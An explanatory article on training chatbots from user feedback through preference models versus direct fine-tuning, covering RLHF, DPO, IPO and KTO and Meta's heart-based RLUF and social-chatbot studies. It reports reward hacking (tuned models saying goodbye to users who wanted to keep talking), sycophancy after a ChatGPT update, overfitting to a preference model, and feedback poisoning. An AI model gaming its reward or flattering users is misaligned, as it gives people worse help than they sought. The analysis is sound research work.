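# Learning from user feedback through a preference model instead of fine-tuning on user conversations

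## Two ways for user feedback to change a model

A language model writes text by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment) and picking one. Companies that run such models as chatbots or coding assistants can see how people react to each reply. Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart. Implicit feedback is a rating the company infers from what users do, such as rephrasing a request, keeping a suggested edit or leaving the chat. Both kinds give the company information about which replies people like, which it can use to change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

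A company can use feedback to change a language model's weights in two ways. On the direct route, it trains the language model on users' conversations, or on labelled replies from them. On the preference-model route, it first trains a second model, the preference model (most papers call it a reward model), to score a reply by how much people will probably like it. It then tunes the language model to write replies that score well. The base model is the language model before tuning on feedback, and the tuned model is the language model afterwards.

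The preference-model route began in 2017 with simulated robots and Atari games, and from 2019 researchers used it to train models that summarize text. The approach is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to general instructions at OpenAI, using judgements from about 40 hired contractors. Methods that work without a separate preference model followed in 2023 and 2024. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version at Meta that uses ratings from ordinary chatbot users.

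### One rated chat on each route

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, and gives a street address and the name of a sick child. The chatbot includes both in the letter, and the user taps thumbs-up. The company now has the prompt, the reply and the rating.

The simplest direct use of this record is supervised fine-tuning. The company feeds the prompt to the base model and adjusts the weights so that the recorded reply becomes more probable, token by token. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

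$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the reply, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns. The loss reaches zero only if the model gives the recorded letter a probability of 1, street address and all. The user's own turns usually serve as context only: trainers mask earlier turns from the loss, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, so the model gets no practice in writing them. The rating merely decides whether the chat goes into the training set. A thumbs-down is hard to use at all, because ordinary fine-tuning works from examples of desired behaviour, a limitation that Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, point out.

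On the preference-model route, the prompt, reply and rating all go into the preference model's training data. The preference model learns to predict the rating from the prompt and reply, so a thumbs-down is as usable as a thumbs-up. Then, during tuning, the company gives the base model a prompt, possibly this same one, and the base model writes a new reply, which the preference model scores. The old letter can affect the tuned model only through these scores because, as Pappu and colleagues describe it, tuning uses the prompts and discards the recorded targets.

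### Turning ratings into scores

A preference model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. The training method depends on the form of the feedback.

Some products show two replies side by side and ask which is better. For such pairs, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in scores into a probability:

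$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the preference model scores one reply at 1.2 and the other at 0.2, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring reply is 73%. Training minimizes

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

with $y_w$ the reply the person chose and $y_l$ the one the person rejected. In the example the loss is 0.31 if the person agreed with the scores and 1.31 if not, so a surprising choice moves the weights more than an expected one. Choices can also be close to arbitrary. Lambert reproduces a comparison that ChatGPT once offered in which the two replies had almost the same content.

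A thumb or a heart concerns one reply, with nothing to compare it against. Here the preference model can predict the chance of a positive rating, $p = \sigma(r(x,y))$, and train on the binary cross-entropy loss

$$L_{\text{single}} = -\big[\,z \log p + (1-z)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

where $z$ is 1 for a positive rating and 0 otherwise. A score of 1.2 now means a 77% chance of a thumbs-up. Han and colleagues used this loss for heart reactions, and each of their training examples held up to ten turns of conversation history along with the latest prompt, the reply and the label.

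Single ratings are easier to collect than pairs, but they mix the quality of the reply with the effect of the prompt. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so anything about the prompt that makes people rate generously or harshly cancels out when the replies are compared. With single ratings that effect remains, so if people who ask for birthday poems give more hearts than people who ask about tax forms, the preference model partly learns which topics attract hearts.

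### Tuning the base model on the scores

A company could now push the base model towards whatever scores highest. The trouble is that the preference model has learned from replies of the sort the base model writes, and its scores are less trustworthy for anything else. Trainers therefore add a KL penalty, which keeps the tuned model's output probabilities close to the base model's. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a second reason for the penalty: it stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. In the notation of Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, the tuned model $\pi$ should maximize

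$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model, and the KL term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the replies that the tuned model writes. A larger $\eta$ gives the scores more weight against the penalty. The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\eta\, r(x,y)\big)}{Z(x)}$$

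The formula multiplies each reply's base probability by the exponential of $\eta$ times its score, then divides by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to 1.

In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible replies. The base model writes reply A 60% of the time and reply B 40% of the time, and the preference model scores A at 0 and B at 1. At $\eta = 1$, A keeps its weight of 0.6 while B's becomes 0.4 × 2.72, or 1.09, so B's share rises to about 64%. At $\eta = 3$, the multiplier is about 20 and B's share is about 93%. A reply that the base model would never write stays at zero, whatever its score. The formula treats mistaken scores the same as deserved ones, so B's share would still reach 93% at $\eta = 3$ if its extra point came from an error in the preference model.

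Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real chatbot because it sums over every possible reply, so companies use approximations. One common method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores the model's replies and adjusts its weights in small steps towards the better ones. Another is best-of-N sampling, which generates N replies and keeps the one with the highest score. Han and colleagues generated four replies per prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty. Companies can repeat the whole cycle by having people rate the tuned model's replies and retraining the preference model on the new ratings.

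### Direct preference learning

The exact solution also makes it possible to drop the separate preference model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to express the score in terms of the two language models:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \frac{1}{\eta}\log Z(x)$$

Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels, because both replies answer the same prompt. What remains is a loss on the language model's own probabilities, the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

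$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The two-reply example confirms the algebra. At $\eta = 1$, B went from 40% to 64% and A from 60% to 36%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are about 0.48 for B and −0.52 for A. They differ by 1, which is the gap in scores that produced the change. The tuned model's probabilities thus imply a score for every reply.

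DPO takes less compute and is more stable than PPO, but it is a direct route. Each training step raises the probability of the recorded reply that the person chose and lowers the probability of the one they rejected. If the landlord letter won a side-by-side comparison, DPO trains the chatbot to write that letter.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identified a weakness in DPO when data are scarce. Suppose 80% of people would prefer reply A to reply B, but only three have voted, all for A. The Bradley-Terry model can match a unanimous vote only with an infinite gap in scores, so the best solution under DPO gives B a probability of zero, however strong the KL penalty. A separate preference model tends to avoid this in practice because trainers regularize it, which keeps its scores finite. The paper's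 alternative to DPO, identity preference optimization (IPO), still trains directly on the recorded pairs, but uses a squared loss that pulls the gap between the two replies' log-ratios towards a fixed, finite target.

DPO and IPO both need pairs of replies. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), introduced by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues in *KTO* (2024), needs only a good or bad label on a single reply, which is the form most product feedback takes. The implied score is $r_\theta = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_0)$, and $z_0$ is a reference level estimated from how far the model has drifted overall. The default loss is $1 - \sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0))$ for a liked reply and $1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta))$ for a disliked one, where $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss levels off. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes KTO as a variant of logistic regression,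 which makes it the direct counterpart of the cross-entropy loss for single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Like DPO and IPO, KTO raises or lowers the probability of the recorded reply in the language model itself.

### What "not fine-tuning on user conversations" can mean

A company on the preference-model route may say that it does not fine-tune its chatbot on user conversations. That statement has at least three readings:

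- No text from a user's conversation is a training target. The company never trains the model to reproduce a recorded prompt or reply, which leaves open what else it does with the text.
- User prompts are still reused for practice. The recorded replies and ratings stay out of the tuning stage, but the model answers real users' prompts there and learns from the scores of its new answers.
- No user text reaches the tuned model's training at all. Practice prompts come from staff, public datasets or another model, and users influence the result only through the preference model's scores.

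Real systems often meet only the first of these conditions. Ouyang and colleagues used three datasets: about 13,000 prompts with replies written by contractors for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts with ranked replies for the preference model, and 31,000 unlabeled prompts for the final tuning. All 31,000 came from users of OpenAI's API. OpenAI filtered personal details out of the training prompts and capped each user's contribution at 200 prompts. These precautions would have little point if the model weren't trained on users' prompts. Han and colleagues also tuned on prompts from Meta's live product.

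The strictest reading is achievable. In Cho and Sun's procedure, once the preference model exists, the company produces the improved replies "without any further access" to the feedback data. When the exact solution is intractable, they use best-of-N sampling when answering, which leaves the base model's weights unchanged. But the promise covers only the feedback stage. If the company had already fine-tuned the base model on user chats, those chats have already affected its weights.

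### Three claims for the preference model

The separate preference model requires extra training and adds a possible source of error. Its scores must be accurate on replies that no one has rated, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists this assumption as one of the two approximations built into the method. The model should offer a benefit that justifies these drawbacks, and the three candidates are lower data needs, better privacy, and more resistance to manipulation and poisoning.

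A preference model can reduce the human input needed, because it can rate the practice replies that people can't get to. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives this as the reason for having one. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on creative writing, using fine-tuned stand-ins for expert judgement. They updated the stand-ins whenever the model began to over-optimize them. They recovered full performance with a third of the expert samples, and 80% of it with as little as a twentieth. However, their experts gave written comments, which carry much more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

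In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) show theoretically that a preference model can learn from fewer comparisons than DPO. They construct a task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect what people like. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, while a preference model that looks for a sparse answer gets down to roughly $k\log d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, DPO needs about 14 times as much data, ignoring constants. They also prove that DPO does at least as well, even with unlimited data, when the preference model is too weak to represent what people want but the language model is not. A direct method can also compensate for lower efficiency by using more data. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO to learn from single labels because they are cheaper and more plentiful than pairs.

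Tuning through a preference model may help protect users' privacy, because the tuned model receives only scores and so should have little of their text to reveal. Pappu and colleagues found less memorization (the ability to reproduce a near-copy of a training example from its beginning) with this method than with direct fine-tuning. The preference model still receives the full record, and the boiler letter shows how much a record can contain.

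Resistance to bad feedback is the least settled of the three. Feedback poisoning means giving dishonest ratings to change how the model behaves for others. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) treats DPO as a source of additional vulnerabilities, and Pappu and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers had to corrupt a relatively large share of the preference model's data to affect the tuned model. But both routes learn from the same labels, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) warns that corrupted comparisons can mislead either one. Honest ratings can also do damage, because people sometimes prefer flattery to a correct answer, and a preference model that predicts their ratings accurately will then score the flattery higher.

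## Meta's model of which replies get a heart

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot, can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. Han and colleagues trained a preference model, P[Love], to estimate the chance that a reply will get a heart. They then tuned a much larger language model to write replies that P[Love] scores higher, and tested it on live users. They call this method reinforcement learning from user feedback (RLUF). Their paper is the fullest public account of using a preference model to learn from ordinary users' ratings.

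### Why hearts

Meta also had thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to choose from. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to read as good or bad, and connected to long-term satisfaction. They concede that the choice often begins with "vibes", but they tested the link to long-term satisfaction with a regression. It looked at whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, controlling for how heavily each person used the chatbot on that first day.

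Users who gave hearts to a larger share of their first-day replies were more likely to stay. Each extra 10 percentage points was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. For someone who received ten replies on the first day, 10 percentage points is one heart. The difference is small. If half of new users would otherwise stay, 8% higher odds would raise that to about 52%. This is also only a correlation, since people who like the chatbot on their first day will probably both give hearts and come back. A chatbot that gets more hearts therefore won't necessarily keep more users.

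Every reply without a heart counted as a 0 in the training data, and almost all of those zeros came from people who didn't react. Even a correct answer to a tax question usually gets a 0. P[Love] is therefore trained to predict whether someone will press a heart, which depends on the occasion as well as the reply. Hearts clustered in emotional conversations with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat warmly.

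### A hundred million replies for a hundred thousand hearts

Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart. Meta's training set held a million conversations, 100,000 of them with hearts. At one heart per thousand replies, it takes about 100 million replies to collect that many. (The figure would be lower if Meta reached 100,000 partly by repeating examples.)

A random million replies would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, and a model could have been right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. Meta therefore upsampled the hearts to 10% of the data. That makes the raw predictions far too high for live traffic, but the error is easy to correct. If $q$ is the model's prediction and $p$ is the true rate, then

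$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{0.001/0.999}{0.1/0.9} \approx \frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{1}{111}$$

The correction divides the odds by 111, so a prediction of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, becomes odds of 1 to 111, a true rate of about 0.9%. A prediction of 10% corresponds to the average reply's 0.1%, and even a prediction of 90% means only a 7.5% chance of a heart. The correction shifts every score's log-odds by the same constant, so it doesn't change the ranking of replies, which is all that best-of-N sampling uses.

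Few companies have 100 million replies to draw on. Thumbs may be somewhat less rare than hearts, at least among professionals. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) found that Google's developers rated 0.6% of turns in a coding chat they use, which came to about 200 ratings from 372 people in nine weeks. At that rate, a company would need about 186,000 developers to collect 100,000 ratings in the same period. A preference model still depends on scarce explicit feedback, but it gets more use out of each rating.

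### Can single ratings rank replies?

P[Love] is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Han and colleagues tested it on 5,000 conversations that took place after the last training example. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time (an AUROC of 0.85). But the two replies come from different conversations, so a model could do well just by recognizing the kinds of chat in which people give hearts. Tuning requires the model to rank several replies to the same prompt, which is harder.

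Han and colleagues tested whether single ratings can teach a model to pick the better of two replies. They took a public dataset of paired comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, kept one reply at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the annotator had chosen it and 0 if not. They then trained a preference model on these single labels and tested it on unseen pairs. It was about 3% less accurate than a model trained on full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples.

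The experiment shows that losing the pairing does little harm by itself, but it doesn't test the difficulty that hearts pose. In Meta's data, some topics attract more hearts than others, so the prompt can predict the label. The experiment ruled this out by choosing at random which reply to keep, which made every prompt equally likely to end up with a 1 or a 0.

Another team at Meta did find that single labels fell short in a product. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes tuning a model that rewrites advertisements, using past click rates as the feedback. A preference model trained on individual ads was worse at ranking similar texts, so the team built about 7 million pairs from ads that differed only in their wording, where each version had at least 2,000 views. The preference model trained on these pairs still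 picked the better of two unseen texts only about 57% of the time. But in a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, tuning on its scores raised click rates by 6.7% compared with a model trained to imitate curated ads. A preference model can apparently be wrong about individual pairs quite often and still improve a language model.

Chatbot users rarely supply matched pairs of this kind, because their conversations differ. The best evidence that P[Love] can judge replies apart from their topics is a test of ten earlier candidate versions of the chatbot. Han and colleagues had each version answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged its P[Love] scores. They then compared these averages with how much each version had changed the rate of heart reactions in live A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions. The correlation was 0.95, and differences in topic cannot explain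 it because the prompts were identical. Ten versions is a small sample, but a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation would still run from about 0.80 to 0.99.

Meta can therefore use P[Love] to spot a new version that would get fewer hearts before releasing it. Han and colleagues recommend this only alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety. They also found that very long-term signals, such as whether users return, can be much harder to predict. None of the ten versions had been tuned to score well on P[Love], which matters because tuning favors replies that the preference model overrates.

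### Mixing hearts with helpfulness and safety

The base model was an instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, nearly nine times the size of P[Love]. Hearts don't measure everything that matters in a reply, so Han and colleagues also used two other preference models to tune it. A 70-billion-parameter model scored helpfulness and was trained on annotators' paired comparisons. An 8-billion-parameter model scored safety and was trained on annotators' judgements of replies to adversarial prompts.

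Each preference model had its own set of prompts. The safety prompts tried to provoke harmful replies, the helpfulness prompts came from annotators and production traffic, and the heart prompts came from production traffic. The tuned models all gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. They differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a "moderate" version and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one. Hearts thus made up about 9% of the total weight in the moderate version and 23% in the aggressive one.

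The tuning procedure, best-of-N sampling with four replies per prompt, came from *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024), written by a team that overlapped with Meta's RLUF team. A run took about 10,000 steps of 128 examples each. If each example is one prompt, the preference models scored more than 5 million new replies across the three tasks, compared with the 100,000 hearts users had supplied. The run used 256 Nvidia H100 chips for one to two days.

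Because the prompt sets were separate, P[Love] scores alone determined which of the four replies won on a heart prompt, even if the winner was charming but useless. The helpfulness model could only counteract the effect on the shared weights when training used its own prompts.

Adding a signal from users can also disrupt a mix of training signals that was working. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to ChatGPT's training for an April 2025 update. It withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had become noticeably sycophantic.

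### The live test

Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions and gave each version at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Live heart rate | 0.1% | 0.1097% | 0.128% |
| Relative change | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Extra hearts per million replies (95% interval) | – | 97 (7 to 187) | 280 (187 to 374) |
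| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains are tiny in absolute terms. The aggressive version received about 1,280 hearts per million replies, compared with 1,000 for the baseline, and more than 99.8% of its replies still got none. It almost certainly did increase hearts. The moderate version's gain is less certain than it looks, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as an independent trial although Meta had assigned whole users to each version. A person who likes giving hearts may give several, so the true uncertainty is larger than they calculated. If the variance were only 17% greater than they assumed, the moderate version's interval would include zero.

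P[Love] predicted the change in heart rates fairly well, even for models tuned to score highly on it. Average P[Love] scores rose by 18% and 33%, while live heart rates rose by 9.7% and 28%. Because of upsampling, the two measures are on slightly different scales, and both predicted rises fall within the uncertainty of the live results. So the problems that followed were not caused by P[Love] mispredicting hearts.

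Helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose. Han and colleagues report losses of 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but these percentages have little meaning because the helpfulness model was trained on pairs of replies, where only the difference between two scores counts. Adding 10 to every score would shrink the percentages without changing which replies the model prefers. The Bradley-Terry formula converts score differences into preference rates, which are easier to interpret. Provided Meta did not rescale the scores, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to its reply about 56% of the time. They would prefer the baseline's reply to the moderate version's about 52% of the time.

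Safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point in both tuned versions, so the heavier weight did not appear to harm safety more. Han and colleagues say helpfulness and safety were largely maintained, which is reasonable for the moderate version but generous for the aggressive one.

Meta chose hearts partly because users who give them tend to stay. The published results of the live test cover hearts but not retention, so they don't show whether retention rose along with hearts.

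### The "bye" shortcut

Replies changed most visibly in tone, becoming more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Their length stayed within 2% of the baseline's. The heart rate rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The tuned models also became more likely to end conversations. The share of replies containing "bye" roughly quadrupled in the aggressive version, and both tuned versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times and the aggressive version kept saying goodbye. Han and colleagues saw this behavior most often when the prompt was unclear or contained no real instruction.

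This happened because many people give hearts as they leave a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one, so P[Love]'s high scores for farewells were accurate. But in those conversations the user was usually leaving already, and the farewell was a polite response. Tuning on these scores taught the chat model to say goodbye to people who wanted to keep talking. This is reward hacking, which can happen even when users are honest and the labels are correct.

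Best-of-N sampling can quickly amplify even a rare habit. If 0.72% of replies contain "bye", about 2.8% of groups of four contain at least one. A preference model that always ranked farewells highest would select one for 2.8% of prompts in the first round, before the weights had changed. The actual preference for farewells is weaker, and the KL penalty and the other two tasks counteract it, but the process repeats for thousands of steps.

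Saying "bye" can account for only a small part of the extra hearts. If messages containing the word get twice as many hearts as average, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% should lift the overall rate by about 2%, compared with the 28% that Meta measured. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone and from farewells that don't use the word. It is harder to say whether that warmth is also a kind of hack, because a lonely person may get exactly what they wanted from a kinder reply, and we can't tell from a heart whether the user valued comfort or good information.

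The moderate version also achieved only about a third of the aggressive version's gain in hearts but more than 60% of its rise in "bye", and it had already lost half its follow-up questions. Han and colleagues classify it as free of visible reward hacking because it did not repeat farewells turn after turn, which is a fairly forgiving standard.

### Refusals and false answers

Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, so P[Love] sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. Some of the feedback was adversarial, with users rewarding replies that the chatbot should not have written. Han and colleagues tried removing such data with a small safety classifier, but this reduced the bias only marginally. They left the adversarial examples in and relied on the separate safety model during tuning.

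A safety model can counteract harmful behavior however it arose, whereas a filter has to catch bad ratings one at a time. But the safety model protects only against harms it can detect, and it may miss a false statement about a medicine or a company because nothing in the text looks unsafe.

P[Love] would not catch it either. Han and colleagues found it poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, even though people did give hearts to factual answers that seemed correct to them. Users often cannot judge the answer to a question they ask, so they can give a heart to a confident answer that is wrong. Han and colleagues concluded that P[Love] was probably useful only for improving tone and style. For factual accuracy, the system depended on what the helpfulness model had learned from annotators.

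### Proposed remedies

Han and colleagues' remedy was to try several weights and compare the results. This is enough to avoid the worst behaviour, but reducing the side effects still means getting fewer hearts.

Their most specific proposal is to require a minimum helpfulness score, whereas the existing system only combines helpfulness with other scores. The model would still write four replies, but a reply's heart score would count only if the reply was helpful enough. A farewell to someone who has just said hello should fail that test, while a farewell to someone who is leaving should pass. Reasoning research already uses similar filters. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025), one training procedure takes the best of several attempts at a mathematics problem and skips the problem if no attempt reaches the correct answer. Xu and colleagues likewise report that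 constraints dealt with severe reward hacking on coding benchmarks. However, a program can check answers in mathematics and code, while in conversation the test would rely on a preference model's score, which has its own errors that tuning could exploit.

Han and colleagues also suggest improving preference models by making them larger, having them reason explicitly, or training them on cleaner data. Size alone seems unlikely to fix the "bye" problem, since a model that predicts hearts better would predict even more accurately that farewells get them. Cleaner data looks more promising. For example, Meta could leave out replies to people who were already signing off.

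For the same reason, a safeguard that Jiang and colleagues used for ads has limits. Their model began to produce irrelevant or repetitive text when they tuned it for too long. They decided when to stop by monitoring it with a second preference model, trained on a different part of the data, and by having people compare a small number of outputs. A second model can expose quirks that the first picked up by chance. It would not expose a real pattern in how users in general give hearts, so the human readers would have to catch the problem with "bye".

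Han and colleagues found the change in tone through manual inspection and a sentiment classifier, and they say this approach does not scale and misses subtler changes. A company knows roughly what annotators' scores reward because annotators follow written guidelines, but users who give hearts have no such guidelines. Han and colleagues also propose trying other signals, such as retention or trust. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) later judged preference models built on user signals unsuitable for directly tuning Meta's social chatbots.

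### How much user text reaches the tuned model

Meta's system doesn't use recorded replies as training targets, so it meets the loosest definition of "not fine-tuning on user conversations". But it does reuse real users' prompts in training, both to teach the model to earn hearts and for part of the helpfulness task, which the strictest definition rules out.

Reusing a user's request as a practice prompt can train the model on private details in that request. If the user who asked for a letter to a landlord included a street address, all four new letters would probably contain it, and training would make the winning letter more probable. Meta would therefore train on the user's address even though it had discarded the original letter. Han and colleagues state that they analysed user interactions in de-identified form, which should reduce this risk, but they do not describe what de-identification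 removed.

Prompts written by staff or by another model would close this path. They might also make the tuning worse, because Han and colleagues found it important for practice prompts to resemble each preference model's training data, which for P[Love] was a million real conversations.

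## Meta's social chatbots: user signals for ranking replies

Meta also lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of the language model behind these characters, which they developed from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 between January 2024 and April 2025. Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight came after. Their stated goal was to increase engagement. Like the team behind P[Love], they trained preference models to predict how users would react, but they eventually gave those models a much smaller role.

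### Annotators' comparisons and users' behavior

Nie and colleagues trained their main preference model on comparisons by paid annotators, who read a character's description and the conversation so far and then picked the more engaging of two replies. They trained the 70-billion-parameter model with the Bradley-Terry loss and used its scores for reinforcement learning. A variant that takes both replies together as input served only as a second check when they evaluated new versions.

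They also trained user-signal models, most of them with 8 billion parameters. Each one estimates how likely the user is to respond to a reply in a particular way: by writing again within ten minutes, by reacting with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart, or by sending written feedback.

User behavior is free to collect, whereas annotators are expensive. But Nie and colleagues found that user data stayed noisy even after extensive filtering, while they could control exactly what went into the annotators' data. For example, they filtered pairs by how much the two replies differed in length or number of emojis, so that the preference model wouldn't learn to favor replies just for being long or full of emojis.

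Annotators' judgements are noisy too. When three annotators judged the same pairs, trained preference models agreed with a randomly chosen annotator about 60% of the time, barely above the 59% for an untrained model. Where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 67% to about 71%. The comparisons also go out of date quickly. A model trained on data up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply in 72.5% of pairs from the September batch but only 57% of those from October.

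Relying on annotators also reduces users' privacy, because some of the conversations they judge come from real users, although Meta first runs automated checks for high-risk identifiers. A model that predicts thumbs-ups can learn from logs that no person reads.

### Eight public releases

Meta compared each public release with the existing version in a seven-day A/B test. Engagement breadth is the average share of the seven days on which a user engages. Depth is the total engagement, such as messages sent, among users who engage at least once. The table also gives win rates, which measure how often the annotator-trained preference model scores the new version's reply above the old version's.

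| Version | Change in breadth (95% interval) | Change in depth (95% interval) | Win rate, internal testers' prompts | Win rate, users' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% (−1.7 to 1.0) | +3.5% (−0.8 to 8.0) | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| 9 | +1.7% (0.7 to 2.8) | +1.4% (−3.0 to 6.0) | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| 10 | +2.1% (0.9 to 3.3) | +3.8% (0.4 to 7.3) | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | +4.5% (3.5 to 5.5) | +18.2% (15.8 to 20.7) | 63.7% | 66.5% |
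| 12 | +0.05% (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9% (−5.6 to −0.2) | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% (1.6 to 2.7) | +19.4% (17.2 to 21.7) | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| 14 | +8.8% (6.5 to 11.2) | +11.2% (7.4 to 15.2) | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| 15 | +0.4% (−0.1 to 0.9) | +5.0% (4.0 to 6.0) | 50.3% | 55.7% |

Six of the eight releases improved both breadth and depth of engagement. Version 8 lost breadth and version 12 lost depth, so each measure rose in seven releases, which matches Nie and colleagues' report that seven of the eight increased engagement. In four of the six (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14), the intervals for both measures exclude zero.

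These gains can't be attributed to user signals, because each release changed several things at once. Version 9 introduced images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, as much as the release's entire gain. In separate tests, switching to a different reinforcement-learning algorithm raised breadth by 1.5%, and using training prompts from the latest model's chats instead of older ones raised depth by 10.6%. None of the published tests compares a model trained with user-signal scores against one trained without them. Nie and colleagues also caution that model updates don't account for all of the product's cumulative growth.

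### The failure of version 12

In the live test of version 12, released in November 2024, breadth barely moved and depth fell by 2.9%. The version had looked like the biggest improvement yet because the preference model favored its replies 70.7% of the time on users' prompts. On internal testers' prompts, however, the win rate had dropped to 43.7%, meaning the preference model rated the new version worse than the old one. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the preference model couldn't judge reliably. They think the chatbot had overfitted to the user conversations behind the preference model's training data.

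They also describe version 12's emoji use as aggressive and say they corrected it by adjusting the annotation guidelines and training data. This part of the account is questionable, since their own figures for internal prompts show emojis in 16.7% of version 12's replies, down from 20.2% two versions earlier.

Their new rule was to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%. They say later versions followed it, but version 14 reached 68.1% on users' prompts and had the largest gain in breadth of any release. The gap between the two win rates, which was 27 points for version 12 and 11 for version 14, looks like a better warning sign. But one failure is too little evidence to set a threshold.

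The misleading win rates came from the model trained on annotators' comparisons, the less noisy of the two sources. Nie and colleagues nevertheless cite version 12 as a reason to keep user-signal models out of reinforcement learning. Their reasoning makes sense if a noisier reward would fail sooner. The problem doesn't seem to have shown up in the user-signal models' scores either, since scores for continuing and thumbs-up trended upwards from version 7 to version 12.

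### Four biases in user signals

Nie and colleagues found four biases that make user-signal models easy to exploit. One comes from delayed feedback. Suppose a user asks a character to plan a birthday party, and the character first asks how many guests are coming. The user may not react to that question but give a thumbs-up to the plan that follows. A model trained on thumbs-ups then scores a long answer higher than a clarifying question, even when the question made the answer good.

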